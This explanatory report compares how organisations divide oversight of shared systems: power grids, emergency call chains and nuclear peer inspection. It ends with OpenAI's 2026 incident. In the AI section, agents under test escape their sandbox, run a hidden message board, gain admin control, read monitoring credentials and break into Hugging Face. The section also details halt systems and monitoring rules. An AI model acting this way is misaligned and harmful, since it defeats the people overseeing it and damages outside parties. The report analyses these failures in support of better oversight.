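People who run a system learn things about it that never reach a written report. A separate checker may miss them, and staff may stop volunteering information to someone who could get them into trouble. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found some of this at NASA. Headquarters had kept its system safety engineers apart from the mainstream engineers, and they had too little influence on the shuttle's design. Safety staff depended on the programme, and when they wanted to challenge it, they had to do so in meetings where the other side almost always had more information and more capacity for analysis.

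A check works only if the checker notices a fault and then presses the point. Suppose the institute is choosing among three reviewers:

| Reviewer | Chance of noticing a fault | Chance of pressing the point | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| An insider whom the head of computing pays | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| An outsider with separate funding but little access | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| An outsider with separate funding and full access | 70% | 90% | 63% |

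With these numbers, an outsider who sees only what the head of computing sends is slightly worse at checking the system than the insider. Separate funding helps when the reviewer also has access to the logs, the machines and the people who run them. A director who can afford only one reviewer should therefore ask what that person will be allowed to see before asking whom they will report to.

The Aerospace Corporation, which checks rockets for the US Air Force, shows what full access can involve. In 2003 it had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories. Its engineers followed each launch from the design requirements to the review after the flight, and faced no schedule or cost pressure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for launches that went through this process and 14.6 per cent for commercial ones. The figures came from the corporation's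 own briefing, and they compare different rockets and customers, so the checking may explain only part of the gap.

Few organisations could pay for a second engineering staff on that scale. The institute could instead arrange an exchange with a university that runs a similar cluster. For a month each year, each would lend the other an experienced engineer to check its cluster, with full access and reporting to the host's director. An engineer who runs a similar cluster the rest of the year will know which shortcuts to look for.

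## How do arrangements between separate companies differ?

The institute's director can settle a disagreement between the head of computing and her checker, but no director has authority over both the university and the hospital that share a network. If the university thinks the hospital's scanners endanger the network, it can complain, offer money, sue or disconnect itself, but it can't order the hospital to update the scanners or move the hospital's money from its new car park to its computers.

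Separate companies also have more reason to hide their mistakes than research groups in the same organisation, which risk embarrassment but not a lawsuit when they warn each other. Suppose 20 companies share a network, and one of them finds a weakness in its own machines that the others probably have too. A frank report would save each of the 20 an expected £10,000, or £200,000 in all. But people whose data had leaked could use the report in court, at an expected cost to the company of £50,000. The company would lose £40,000 overall by doing what is best for the 20 companies as a whole, so its lawyers will probably advise it not to report the weakness.

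Rival companies must limit what they discuss, even when none of them is at fault. Competition law generally lets them warn one another of a danger, but not exchange price information or agree on a safety standard designed to keep a newcomer out. Members can also often leave if they dislike the rules. For example, unless the law requires a hospital to stay in a shared network, the network can't hold it to rules whose burden exceeds the benefits of membership.

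Companies and governments have tried to solve these problems with compulsory standards, contracts, a custodian appointed by law, and a mutual body that inspects its own members.

### Voluntary rules and the blackout of August 2003

North America's power companies relied on voluntary rules for 35 years. In 1968, after a large blackout, they set up the organisation now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which wrote standards and audited companies against them. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), NERC depended on reciprocity, peer pressure and mutual self-interest to get companies to comply. One standard required each operator to run its system so that it could survive the loss of any single line or power station. After such a loss, the operator had 30 minutes to make the system safe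 against the next one.

FirstEnergy ran the grid in northern Ohio, and American Electric Power (AEP) ran the grid just south of it. Each had a reliability coordinator, an organisation that watched over a wider region. FirstEnergy's was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), and AEP's was PJM.

At 2:14 on the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working, and nobody there realised for over an hour. At 3:05 a high-voltage line touched a tree and switched off, and another did the same at 3:32. A third line, which FirstEnergy and AEP owned jointly, failed for good at 3:41. AEP had seen that line cut out briefly at 2:27 and had telephoned FirstEnergy twice about it. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarms and saw no problem, and AEP's staff treated their own reading as a fluke. As late as 3:56, when PJM called about another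 overloaded line, FirstEnergy's staff thought that AEP "must have lost some major stuff".

| Organisation | What it could not see | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| FirstEnergy | That its alarms had stopped and its lines were failing | Respond to an emergency it did not know about |
| MISO | Most of FirstEnergy's trouble, because its model of the grid was not working | Point to a signed agreement that gave it authority over FirstEnergy |
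| AEP | That FirstEnergy had lost a line at 3:32 | Make FirstEnergy reduce demand |
| PJM | That FirstEnergy had lost a line at 3:32 | Follow an agreed procedure with MISO for trouble near their boundary |

MISO's model was effectively out of use from 12:15 until 4:04. An analyst repaired it at about 1:00, forgot to switch its automatic updates back on, and went to lunch. When his colleagues restarted the updates, the model failed again, because a line in PJM's region had gone out of service and nobody had linked that line's status to MISO's computers.

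AEP asked PJM to relieve the overload by reducing power sales across the region. That would have done little, because most of the power on the overloaded line was going to FirstEnergy's own customers. FirstEnergy needed to disconnect some of them. At 4:05 another of its high-voltage lines failed, and within minutes the blackout spread across parts of eight states and Ontario where about 50 million people lived. It cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

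The Task Force calculated that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that last failure would have prevented the blackout, in which customers eventually lost 61,800 megawatts. If every lost megawatt does the same harm, an operator following the rule for stopping a system would cut the 1,500 once the chance of a wider blackout exceeded 2.4 per cent. FirstEnergy's own customers were using about 12,080 megawatts. A company that counted only its own customers' losses would therefore wait until the chance exceeded 12 per cent, even if it expected all of them to lose power.

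FirstEnergy did not know it faced that choice, so its incentives do not explain what happened. They might matter in a future emergency if the alarms work. The Task Force recommended that operators who cut off customers under approved guidelines be protected from lawsuits and retaliation.

#### What changed when the standards became law

NERC found seven violations of its standards, four of them by FirstEnergy, but had no power to punish any of them. A company that failed a NERC audit did not have to correct the fault. NERC's $13 million budget came from regional councils, which depended on dues from the companies NERC was checking. The Task Force called for compulsory standards with penalties, and a charge on electricity transmission to fund NERC.

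Congress made NERC's standards compulsory in the Energy Policy Act of 2005. A federal regulator now approves the standards and NERC's budget, and the Act allowed fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The first standards became enforceable in 2007. A company can no longer avoid the standards by declining to sign an agreement, as FirstEnergy had done with MISO.

Penalties alone would not have prevented the 2003 blackout. Trees had knocked out three of the most important power lines, and NERC had no standard for trimming trees near lines. The power companies voted on NERC's standards, and the Task Force held them at least as responsible as NERC for rules that were vague or missing. It therefore asked for new standards and for standards to be made enforceable. Whether these two changes have made the grid safer is hard to measure. The north-eastern blackouts of 1965 and 2003 came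 38 years apart, so the absence of another since then is only weak evidence that the changes worked.

### Who was responsible for voltage in Spain?

Spain's grid already had a national operator, Red Eléctrica, and legally binding rules when all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power at 12:33 on 28 April 2025. The collapse took about 90 seconds, according to Digital Substation. Power came back fully after 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

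In Ohio the voltage had fallen too low. In Spain it rose too high, power stations disconnected, and it rose further. Operators keep voltage steady by having power stations and other equipment supply or absorb reactive power, which moves back and forth through the grid without delivering any energy. That was a job for several parties at once, and each of them did part of it:

- Red Eléctrica switched important voltage-control equipment on and off by hand, which slowed its response. Operators also had no live view of the gap between the reactive power that the system needed and what the power stations were supplying, as pv magazine reports.
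- Several conventional power stations fell short of what the rules required of them.
- Wind and solar plants could have helped, but industry associations quoted by Strategic Energy said that the law did not yet let them take part in voltage control. Spain changed the procedure that June.

The official investigators therefore spread the responsibility among Red Eléctrica, the power stations and the rules themselves. According to ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, they concluded that many interacting factors caused the blackout. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, by the British energy research centre UKERC, points out that the investigators identified ineffective voltage control as the key problem and rejected the explanation that the grid lacked inertia, the spinning mass that steadies it. Commentators had looked for a simpler cause in renewable energy or a lack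 of inertia.

Enforceable standards, the American remedy, would have helped with Spain's conventional power stations but not with its wind and solar plants, which were obeying the rules. When technology changes, somebody has to notice that the rules now leave out the people best able to do the job. Spain changed its rules only after the blackout.

The blackout investigation is a useful model for organisations with no shared authority above them. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists a panel of 49 members, led by experts from Austria and Hungary, whose grids the blackout did not affect. Red Eléctrica had a seat but did not run the inquiry. European law required the panel, so nobody had to negotiate whether to create it while deciding whom to blame. The investigation still took almost eleven months.

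### Contracts along a chain

Just before midnight on 9 April 2014, emergency calls stopped reaching 81 call centres in seven American states. More than 11 million people lost 911 service for up to six hours, and over 6,600 calls failed. *April 2014 Multistate 911 Outage* (2014), a report by the US communications regulator, the FCC, found no sign that anyone had died as a result. It attributed the outage to a software error at a call-routing hub in Colorado.

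Almost all the people affected lived in Washington State and Minnesota, where the phone company CenturyLink provided the 911 service and paid another company, Intrado, to route the calls. A call from Seattle could go from the caller's phone company through CenturyLink's and Intrado's networks to Colorado, then back to a call centre in Seattle. Intrado's software numbered every call bound for the older type of line that many call centres used. At 11:54 p.m. the software reached the highest number its designers had allowed and stopped assigning numbers to new calls.

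Intrado had a second hub in Miami that could have taken over at once, but its system classed the fault as minor, so calls did not switch over automatically. Staff did not notice several thousand low-level alarms. CenturyLink says it told Intrado of the trouble at 12:58 a.m., after hearing from call centres. For hours afterwards, both companies wrongly assumed that a separate failure in Oregon was part of the same problem. At about 6 a.m., Intrado found the cause and moved the calls to Miami, and the service recovered almost immediately.

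Everyone else in the chain knew only part of what had happened. Frontier, a local phone company whose customers were hearing busy signals, learned of the outage from a county call centre and could not see into CenturyLink's or Intrado's systems. The call centres had no contract with Intrado in Washington, so they rang CenturyLink, which could not make the repair itself. Several waited on hold for half an hour. AT&T, whose own network was working, deduced from the signals that calls were failing after they reached Intrado. In California, officials at the affected call centres learned of the outage only when the FCC's investigators contacted them.

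#### A chain that coped better

A contractor can detect a failure and alert its client. Comcast, which offers phone service over the internet, relied on a contractor called TCS to work out where its customers' 911 calls should go. For each call TCS directed, the call centre normally sent back a request for the caller's location. On the night of the outage, TCS received far fewer requests than it had directed calls, which set off an alarm. TCS telephoned Comcast at 2:45 a.m., and the companies sent Comcast's 911 calls to a backup emergency centre that TCS ran.

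This was still nearly three hours after the fault began, and calls failed in the meantime. But TCS was measuring whether calls arrived, while Intrado was monitoring whether its equipment reported a serious fault. Intrado has since added an alarm for the percentage of calls that get through in any 15 minutes, and its system can send a single failed call to the other hub. A contract can require this kind of measurement from the start, along with a backup that both sides may use without further negotiation.

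#### What the contracts did to the investigation

Intrado told the FCC that it would be improper to "glue together" a complete picture of the outage, because its customers considered some of the information confidential. An emergency telephone authority in Boulder, Colorado, replied that, in that case, regulators should require companies to share it. The FCC obtains outage reports partly by keeping them confidential, and it could publish many of the details only because the companies agreed. Confidentiality can therefore help a regulator learn the facts while keeping them from the call centres, which need them most.

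The Boulder authority also said that customers could not discipline the companies by leaving, because few firms can route 911 calls and switching is slow and expensive. The FCC agreed that market forces alone were unlikely to keep the service reliable.

The FCC turned to penalties instead. FCC (2015) announced settlements of $16 million with CenturyLink and $1.4 million with Intrado. Verizon, which had used Intrado in California, had already settled for $3.4 million. Together, the settlements come to about $3,150 per lost call. The faulty software was Intrado's, but Intrado paid less than a tenth of the total because the FCC set the amounts by how many call centres each company served directly.

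Although Intrado was responsible for routing the calls, the large fine for CenturyLink is defensible because CenturyLink was accountable to the state for their arrival. It had chosen its contractor and, in the FCC's view, was in the best position to judge the risk. The fine also gives it a reason to write a stricter contract. All three companies also had to supervise their subcontractors more closely and keep an up-to-date list of contacts at the call centres. Some of the emails CenturyLink sent that night had gone to the wrong addresses.

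### A legal custodian for Australia's emergency calls

Australians dial 000, or Triple Zero, in an emergency. The caller's phone company carries the call to a national answering point, which passes it to the police, fire or ambulance service. The communications minister, Anika Wells, said in Critical Comms' *Optus update* that if the company's own network fails, the law requires the call to go through another company's towers. Each phone company therefore depends on its rivals to carry emergency calls when its own network is down.

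On 8 November 2023, the network of Optus, Australia's second-largest phone company, failed. The government asked Richard Bean to review the failure, and he delivered his final report in March 2024. One of his main recommendations was a custodian to oversee the whole Triple Zero emergency call service, from the caller to the ambulance, according to the Australian Government's *Delivering stronger Triple Zero oversight for Australians*. The existing regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), could already enforce each company's duties. The custodian was to make sure that the parts of the service worked together.

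The government created the custodian a year later, in March 2025, as a coordinating unit of the communications department, with no legal powers of its own. On 18 September 2025 another Optus outage stopped Triple Zero calls in several parts of the country, and this time there were deaths. The Nightly's *Watchdog powers to put pressure on telecommunications companies over triple-0 chaos* reports that the government blamed Optus for failing to take measures that could have revealed the outage sooner. Wells faced questions about why the government had not yet carried out all of Bean's recommendations. Parliament received a custodian bill in October and passed it within three weeks, almost two years after the first outage.

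#### What the custodian may do

According to the Parliament of Australia's *Bills Digest No. 22, 2025-26*, the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) has the power to direct phone companies. iTnews' *Labor passes new triple zero laws* (2025) instead describes a Triple Zero Custodian who can act directly to make companies fix problems. Davis's *Triple Zero Custodian Bill passes, as Senate inquiry looms* (2025) explains that the custodian can demand information from the companies through ACMA. The custodian uses this information to monitor the service, find risks and respond faster to outages. ACMA also issues the performance requirements that the custodian wants. The law raised the maximum penalties for companies that fail in their duties.

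The custodian is therefore an overseer with a legal right to information, and a regulator can act on what it finds. This improves on the American chain of 2014, in which no company or public body could see a call's whole journey. But the value of the right depends on how quickly the information arrives. A live count of failed calls could help callers during an outage, whereas a report a week later helps only with the next one.

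The law firm Bird & Bird's *Spotlight on Australia's outages and emergency call services regulation* calls the custodian an independent body. In law, the custodian is the secretary of the communications department (its most senior official) or the secretary's delegate. This gives the public a named person to question. But the same department advises the minister on policy, and it took more than a year and a half to put Bean's custodian into law. A custodian who found that slow government action had made the service less safe would be criticising their own department.

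#### The record so far

The custodian's clearest task was to produce the new performance requirements within six months of the law taking effect. According to iTnews' *Triple Zero Custodian might force telcos to share info*, the custodian has also raised the possibility of making companies share information, and perhaps setting benchmarks for how well they handle emergency calls.

ACMA has taken the most forceful action. In July 2026 it took Optus to the Federal Court, alleging that the company had failed on 1,005 occasions to give customers access to Triple Zero during the September 2025 outage (Cyber Daily, *ACMA takes Optus to court over 2025 Triple Zero failures*, 2026). A large penalty might make every phone company more careful. The case can't show whether the custodian's powers work, because the outage happened before Parliament granted them. The real test will be whether Triple Zero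 calls go through during the next big network failure.

### Nuclear companies that inspect one another

American nuclear companies voluntarily founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, the year of the accident at Three Mile Island. They had a strong common interest in preventing another accident, because one anywhere could turn the public and the government against every plant in the country, however well run.

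The *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) calls the institute's arrangement with its member companies unusual because they oversee it but have given it ample authority to press them to change. Every few years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff who run similar reactors at other companies, and then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The companies' chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, so an executive whose plant is rated 4 has to face colleagues whose business that plant is endangering.

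The ratings also affect what companies pay to insure their plants against damage, because the mutual insurer they own takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. Harm to the public comes under a separate law, the Price-Anderson Act, which the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, reviewed for Congress in 2021. Each company buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute. A careless company therefore puts its competitors' money at risk as well as its own, which gives them a reason to inspect it properly.

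#### Peach Bottom and the regulator

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that INPO can put considerable pressure on a company but also needs the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but it had not changed. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its managers, and early in 1988 both the chairman and the president announced that they were leaving.

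Peer pressure worked only after the plant had shut down, when the owner was losing money every day and needed the NRC's permission to restart. The institute could judge the company's leaders in a way that a government regulator would have found awkward, but only the NRC could close the plant. Membership is voluntary, but outside pressure supports it too. The companies that run nuclear plants have all stayed in, and one that left would have to explain itself to its insurer and the NRC.

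#### How well has it worked?

In *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), NEI, the industry's own association, attributes 20 years of steady improvement in safety and reliability partly to INPO. It also credits the companies' safety culture, a strong independent regulator, and rules that concentrate on the largest risks. Nobody has separated these effects, and every American nuclear company belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with.

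Devanney objects that INPO has become bloated and obsessed with paperwork. A plant's dues are about as large as its liability insurance premium, and he argues that nothing in the system makes INPO weigh safety against cost. Inside a company, a director could overrule a safety reviewer who ignored cost. INPO's members could in principle act together to restrain it, but no chief executive will want to be the one who proposes less attention to nuclear safety.

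Another drawback is that INPO keeps its ratings from the public. This makes it easier for staff to admit mistakes to inspectors, but people who live near a plant can't find out if it received a 4. They have to trust the NRC, which has a close relationship with INPO. The two prepared the NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report* (2026) together for an international review of the country's nuclear safety.

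Other industries would find the institute hard to copy. When it began, most of its members sold electricity in separate territories at regulated prices, so they lost little by showing a visitor how they worked. They also used similar technology, and a disaster at one member would have hurt them all. All three conditions are weaker among phone companies, and Optus's rivals may gain customers when its network fails.

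### The four solutions side by side

| | Compulsory grid standards | Contracts for 911 calls | Triple Zero custodian | INPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt authority | Grid operators and their coordinators, who can order customers cut off | Each company, for its own equipment | None of its own; ACMA can direct phone companies | None of its own; the plant's owner or the NRC can shut it down |
| Funding | Charges that electricity customers ultimately pay | Each customer pays its contractor | The government pays for the custodian; companies pay for their networks | Members' dues |
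| Access to information | Standards require operators to share data | Whatever the contract allows | A legal right to demand it, through ACMA | Inspections by experienced staff from other members |
| Penalty | Fines under federal law | Claims for breach of contract, and the regulator's fines | Court penalties, which ACMA seeks | A poor rating, higher premiums and pressure from other chief executives |
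| Observed weakness | Rules can omit a danger, as with trees in Ohio, or leave out people who could help, as in Spain | No company saw the whole chain, and confidentiality slowed the inquiry | It gained legal powers only after a second, fatal outage, and no major failure has tested them | It could not reform Peach Bottom until the NRC closed the plant |

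## How have AI labs divided responsibility for their own compute and monitoring?

An AI company faces few of the barriers that kept FirstEnergy and its neighbours from acting together in Ohio. Its researchers, engineers and security staff work for the same employer, and its chief executive can move people and money between them. They also depend on the same training clusters, the same internal services that supply those clusters with software, and the same monitoring systems. If a single authority were enough to protect shared infrastructure, AI companies should do it well.

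OpenAI's 2026 case is the most detailed example, because the company published a long account of its own failure. In July it was testing how well its AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) could hack. Without being told to, the agents got out of their sandbox, the isolated environment in which the tests ran, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble as early as May.

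### What OpenAI's staff knew before the breach

Many of OpenAI's research jobs got their software packages from one internal service. In May, agents began using the service to leave one another messages, and later that month to reach the internet. Around 26 May, according to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, an internal team saw an agent using this improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access, but the agents' work continued.

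A second group learned of the message board a month later, after a security tool raised an alert on 27 June about suspicious activity on the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, and saw that agents were using the board and moving through the network. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the on-call staff determined that the evaluation did not need to stop, whereas OpenAI says they "advised" this. Someone who advises has only an input right, and OpenAI's account does not establish who would have given the order if the staff had advised a stop.

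The agents carried on, and late on 4 July their heavy use brought the shared service down. Responders investigating the next day found that somebody had gained administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt version running with new restrictions by 6 July. But the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or realise what the agents' communication meant. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet and had started another message board, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face.

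Responders began stopping the evaluation on 19 July, after a new alert that day. On 20 July, after an exchange with Hugging Face, OpenAI found evidence of its own part in the break-in, and then shut down much more. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the family of research models involved was closed, but on 29 July they found another version still in light use and closed it. A company can't reliably stop a model unless somebody keeps a complete list of where it is running.

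OpenAI had missed other signs. Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found in September that the agents had taken over two Hugging Face users' accounts as early as 13 May and sent unusual files to the site. Other researchers who reviewed his evidence thought the agents had been looking for a way in, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the 13 May event, but the researchers thought the probing went further than OpenAI's report had described. The discovery supports independent checks, since OpenAI had already reviewed the period itself.

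### Divided ownership, poor judgement or pressure to ship?

Poor judgement is the simplest explanation. The responders on 27 June had seen agents communicating and moving through the network, and they let the test run, which in hindsight was wrong. But ExploitGym tests whether models can hack, so an alert about hacking would not have been surprising during it, and the responders may have taken the activity as a sign that the test was working.

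Their judgement also depended on what other people had told them. Suppose a responder initially puts the chance that an evaluation will harm somebody outside the company at 1 per cent, and that each of three independent warning signs is five times as likely to appear if the evaluation will cause such harm as if it won't.

| Warning signs the responder knows about | Chance of outside harm |
|---|---|
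| None | 1% |
| One | 5% |
| Two | 20% |
| Three | 56% |

Suppose that, given the harm each of the two possible mistakes would do, a responder should stop the test at any probability above 10 per cent. Three people who each know of one sign will all let the test run, and will be right to do so given what they know, while one person who knows of two signs will stop it. The real signs together would have raised the probability by less than this, because the May and June observations both concerned agents passing messages through the same service and so were not independent. A responder who knew of both would still have learned that the behaviour had been going on for a month.

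The restart on 7 July is the best evidence that divided ownership mattered. By then one team had seen forbidden internet access, on-call staff had seen the message board, and a third group had found a serious compromise, but the leaders of incident response did not know everything that had been found. OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety or security incident. Recognising it could require specialists in security, safety, training and alignment (the work of making models behave as people intend). Responders who saw a compromised service repaired it, and the agents that had compromised it then resumed their work.

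Responsibility for OpenAI's sandboxes was also loose. *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a Reuters article carried by NDTV, cites three people familiar with the company's practices who said it had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including sandboxes. Researchers often modified these tools for their own work, and the changes were not always tested for security problems. The researchers were in much the same position as the language group that switched off its logs. OpenAI says it now reviews the tools regularly.

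Pressure to release models on schedule explains another part of the failure. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times investigation carried by DT Next, reports that two employees emailed top executives months before the breach to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, and the employees said no extra security followed. Their warning was accurate. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, the company later acknowledged that its monitors for misaligned behaviour, such as deception or unauthorised action, were not active in the evaluations where the incident began.

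A central security unit would not necessarily have changed the executives' answer. Employees told the Times that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, already made many of the daily security decisions. The company had senior leaders with the authority to require more monitoring. Microsoft also had all the authority it needed, and used it to prioritise other things.

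The account of the emails has weaknesses because the employees spoke anonymously and the Times is suing OpenAI over copyright. However, the Times saw the messages, and five people gave Reuters a similar account. They said staff had raised security concerns since before ChatGPT's release, and some had concluded that management cared more about keeping up with competitors. OpenAI says it takes such concerns seriously and has internal channels for them.

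There is also no published evidence that a release date influenced the decision of 27 June or the restart of 7 July. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model that did most of the damage. Deadline pressure can still have an effect, even if nobody mentioned a deadline that night, when it has led a company to skimp on monitors and so left its on-call staff with less information.

Pressure to ship therefore best explains why OpenAI was monitoring so little, and divided ownership best explains why it wasted the warnings it received. Wasting the warnings led more directly to the breach. One well-informed person with the authority to refuse the restart could have prevented the break-in, even with the monitors OpenAI had at the time. A more cautious responder on 27 June could also have prevented it, but a company can't rely on every responder being cautious.

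Better detection alone would not have been enough, because the alert of 27 June had already given OpenAI two weeks to respond. When the company replayed the recorded activity through its newer monitors, they alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI ran this test itself, knowing what had happened.

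### Giving somebody the decision

In August OpenAI promised to centralise its incident response. It is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The protocol will define which behaviours staff must escalate, such as agents communicating across separate runs, and how urgently. It will also specify which teams must join the response and clarify who may pause or end an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a return to normal.

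That last decision right may be the most valuable, given what happened on 7 July. A team that has just repaired a service naturally wants to switch it back on, and it can honestly report that the repair works. But a working repair doesn't show that the agents are safe to run again. To find that out, somebody has to ask everyone who has been watching them.

OpenAI now also pages staff at any hour for the most serious alerts, and those staff may end the experiment. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas during Columbia's last flight, NASA's managers expected engineers to prove that the foam was dangerous.

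The events of 19 July suggest how the rule could help. An alert came at 12:03 (all times UTC). At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. If the rule had applied and the alert had paged staff at once, they would have had to rule out a real danger or pause by about 12:33.

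In a post that August, OpenAI put the computing power needed for monitoring on this scale at roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored models use to generate output. A job that needs 1,000 processors to generate output would therefore need about 200 more for its monitors. If research teams had to take those 200 from their own allocation, each would have a reason to argue that its work was low-risk. A central computing budget would remove that incentive.

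The August plan is weaker on accountability for the result because it refers to teams and decision rights without naming the person who will hold each right. If security, safety and research staff can all stop an experiment, one of them is more likely to do so in time. But if none of them does, the chief executive may find that each team thought another was dealing with it.

OpenAI has since put substantial resources into the work. Reuters reported in November that Thibault Sottiaux, a senior executive who oversees product development, had taken charge of an initiative to secure the company's internal systems. In August he had reassigned a quarter of its production engineers to security. Britain's Government Cyber Unit can't move departments' staff like this. But Sottiaux presumably also has product launches to worry about, so he may face the same conflict as NASA's shuttle managers. OpenAI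 says its security approach is under Stuckey, so outsiders can't easily tell which of the two is responsible for the sandboxes.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, recommends safeguards for the most capable models. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. The advisory group therefore has an input right, the leadership has the decision right, and the board committee can demand an explanation. This division is sensible if the board committee hears about a rejected recommendation in time to object. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that models now need a safety review before they advance from research to use by staff, and again before release. It says the advisory group "may" review the resulting decisions, so somebody else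 evidently chooses which ones it sees.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

While OpenAI was centralising its response to incidents, it appeared to be decentralising the work of Preparedness, the team it created to track catastrophic risks from its models. The press reported in August 2026 that the company had split the team's work by subject. OpenAI replied that one head of safety oversaw all of the work.

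A lab can distribute responsibility for safety work by splitting it by subject, and still keep accountability in one place by having the teams report to a common superior. Specialists in biological weapons may do better work alongside other biologists than in a general safety team. The risk is that no team deals with a problem that spans several subjects. The July incident involved hacking, agents that communicated without permission, and models that cheated on a test, so three specialist groups might each have seen only part of it.

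A single head of safety protects against this only if the information reaches them. On-call staff found the message board in June, but the leaders of incident response, who were presumably senior to them, still did not know about it in July. To judge whether the arrangement works, it would help to know whether the head of safety sees every group's findings together, controls the groups' budgets, and can delay a model.

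OpenAI had made a similar change the year before. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela left his post as head of Preparedness less than a year after taking over from Aleksander Mądry. A spokesperson said that OpenAI had consolidated all governance under the Safety Advisory Group and spread the preparedness work across several teams. Centralising oversight while distributing the operational work is a reasonable way to divide responsibility.

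The one-year terms for the advisory group's leaders are harder to defend. OpenAI says they balance continuity with fresh perspectives, but a leader may be gone before the results of their decisions appear. The director of the Navy's reactor programme serves for at least eight years, though that may be too long for AI, which changes much faster than naval reactors.

### The stop that failed in September

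The new arrangements had their first serious test on 20 September, when a research model in training got through a gap in its internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. The monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

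According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, OpenAI said the failure of the automatic stop had led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The staff seem to have assumed that the run was allowed to continue because it was still going. This is a version of Sagan's social shirking in which people rely on a machine. When a backup usually acts first, the people meant to step in if it fails can become less sure of their authority to do so.

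| Alert | First response | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | On-call staff judged that the evaluation need not stop | It continued until the shared service failed a week later |
| 5 July | Responders took the service offline that day | Evaluations resumed two days later |
| 19 July | Responders investigated | They began stopping the evaluation after about five and a half hours |
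| 20 September | A person began reviewing the alert within three minutes | Staff stopped the run after about two and a half hours |

The trend is encouraging, though it rests on only four alerts of different kinds. Detection had clearly improved by September, but the decision to stop the run was still slow, even though OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule the month before. If the rule covered this alert, the run lasted about two hours longer than it should have. The staff had a rule, a working monitor and the ability to stop the run by hand, and needed only an instruction to do so if the automatic stop failed.

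OpenAI made more cautious decisions after the public disaster. It paused some training, testing and other work in which its most capable models used tools. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that training resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet. The company also decided not to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security concerns raised by its researchers. Earlier in the year, according to the Times, executives had put the release date ahead of a similar concern.

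Stopping a model may also be less disruptive than executives fear. In August OpenAI moved its Astra model into more secure environments, and over the following week the computing power allocated to models of that class fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The halted project still loses time, but most of its computing power is used elsewhere. OpenAI should therefore be willing to stop a model on weaker evidence, even if some stops prove unnecessary.

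The same figures show a limit to stopping one model at a time. If the danger lies in the shared sandbox or the network, moving the machines to another model does not remove it. Whoever orders the stop has to decide whether the fault is in the model, the infrastructure or, as in July, both.

### Control Room

On 9 November OpenAI announced a central halt system called Control Room, which can stop a research job within 35 seconds of receiving the instruction. It covers research work in which a model generates output, including training, evaluation and data processing. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains how it works:

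1. A researcher starts a job, and the job requests an identification number from Control Room. If the model will act as an agent, the job must be linked to an approved safety case.
2. Each time the job needs output from a model, the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether that number is still authorised.
3. If somebody has ordered a halt, the software refuses. The rest of the job may keep running, but the model produces nothing more for it.

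The 35-second delay occurs because the software briefly stores recent authorisations to cope with the number of requests. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero.

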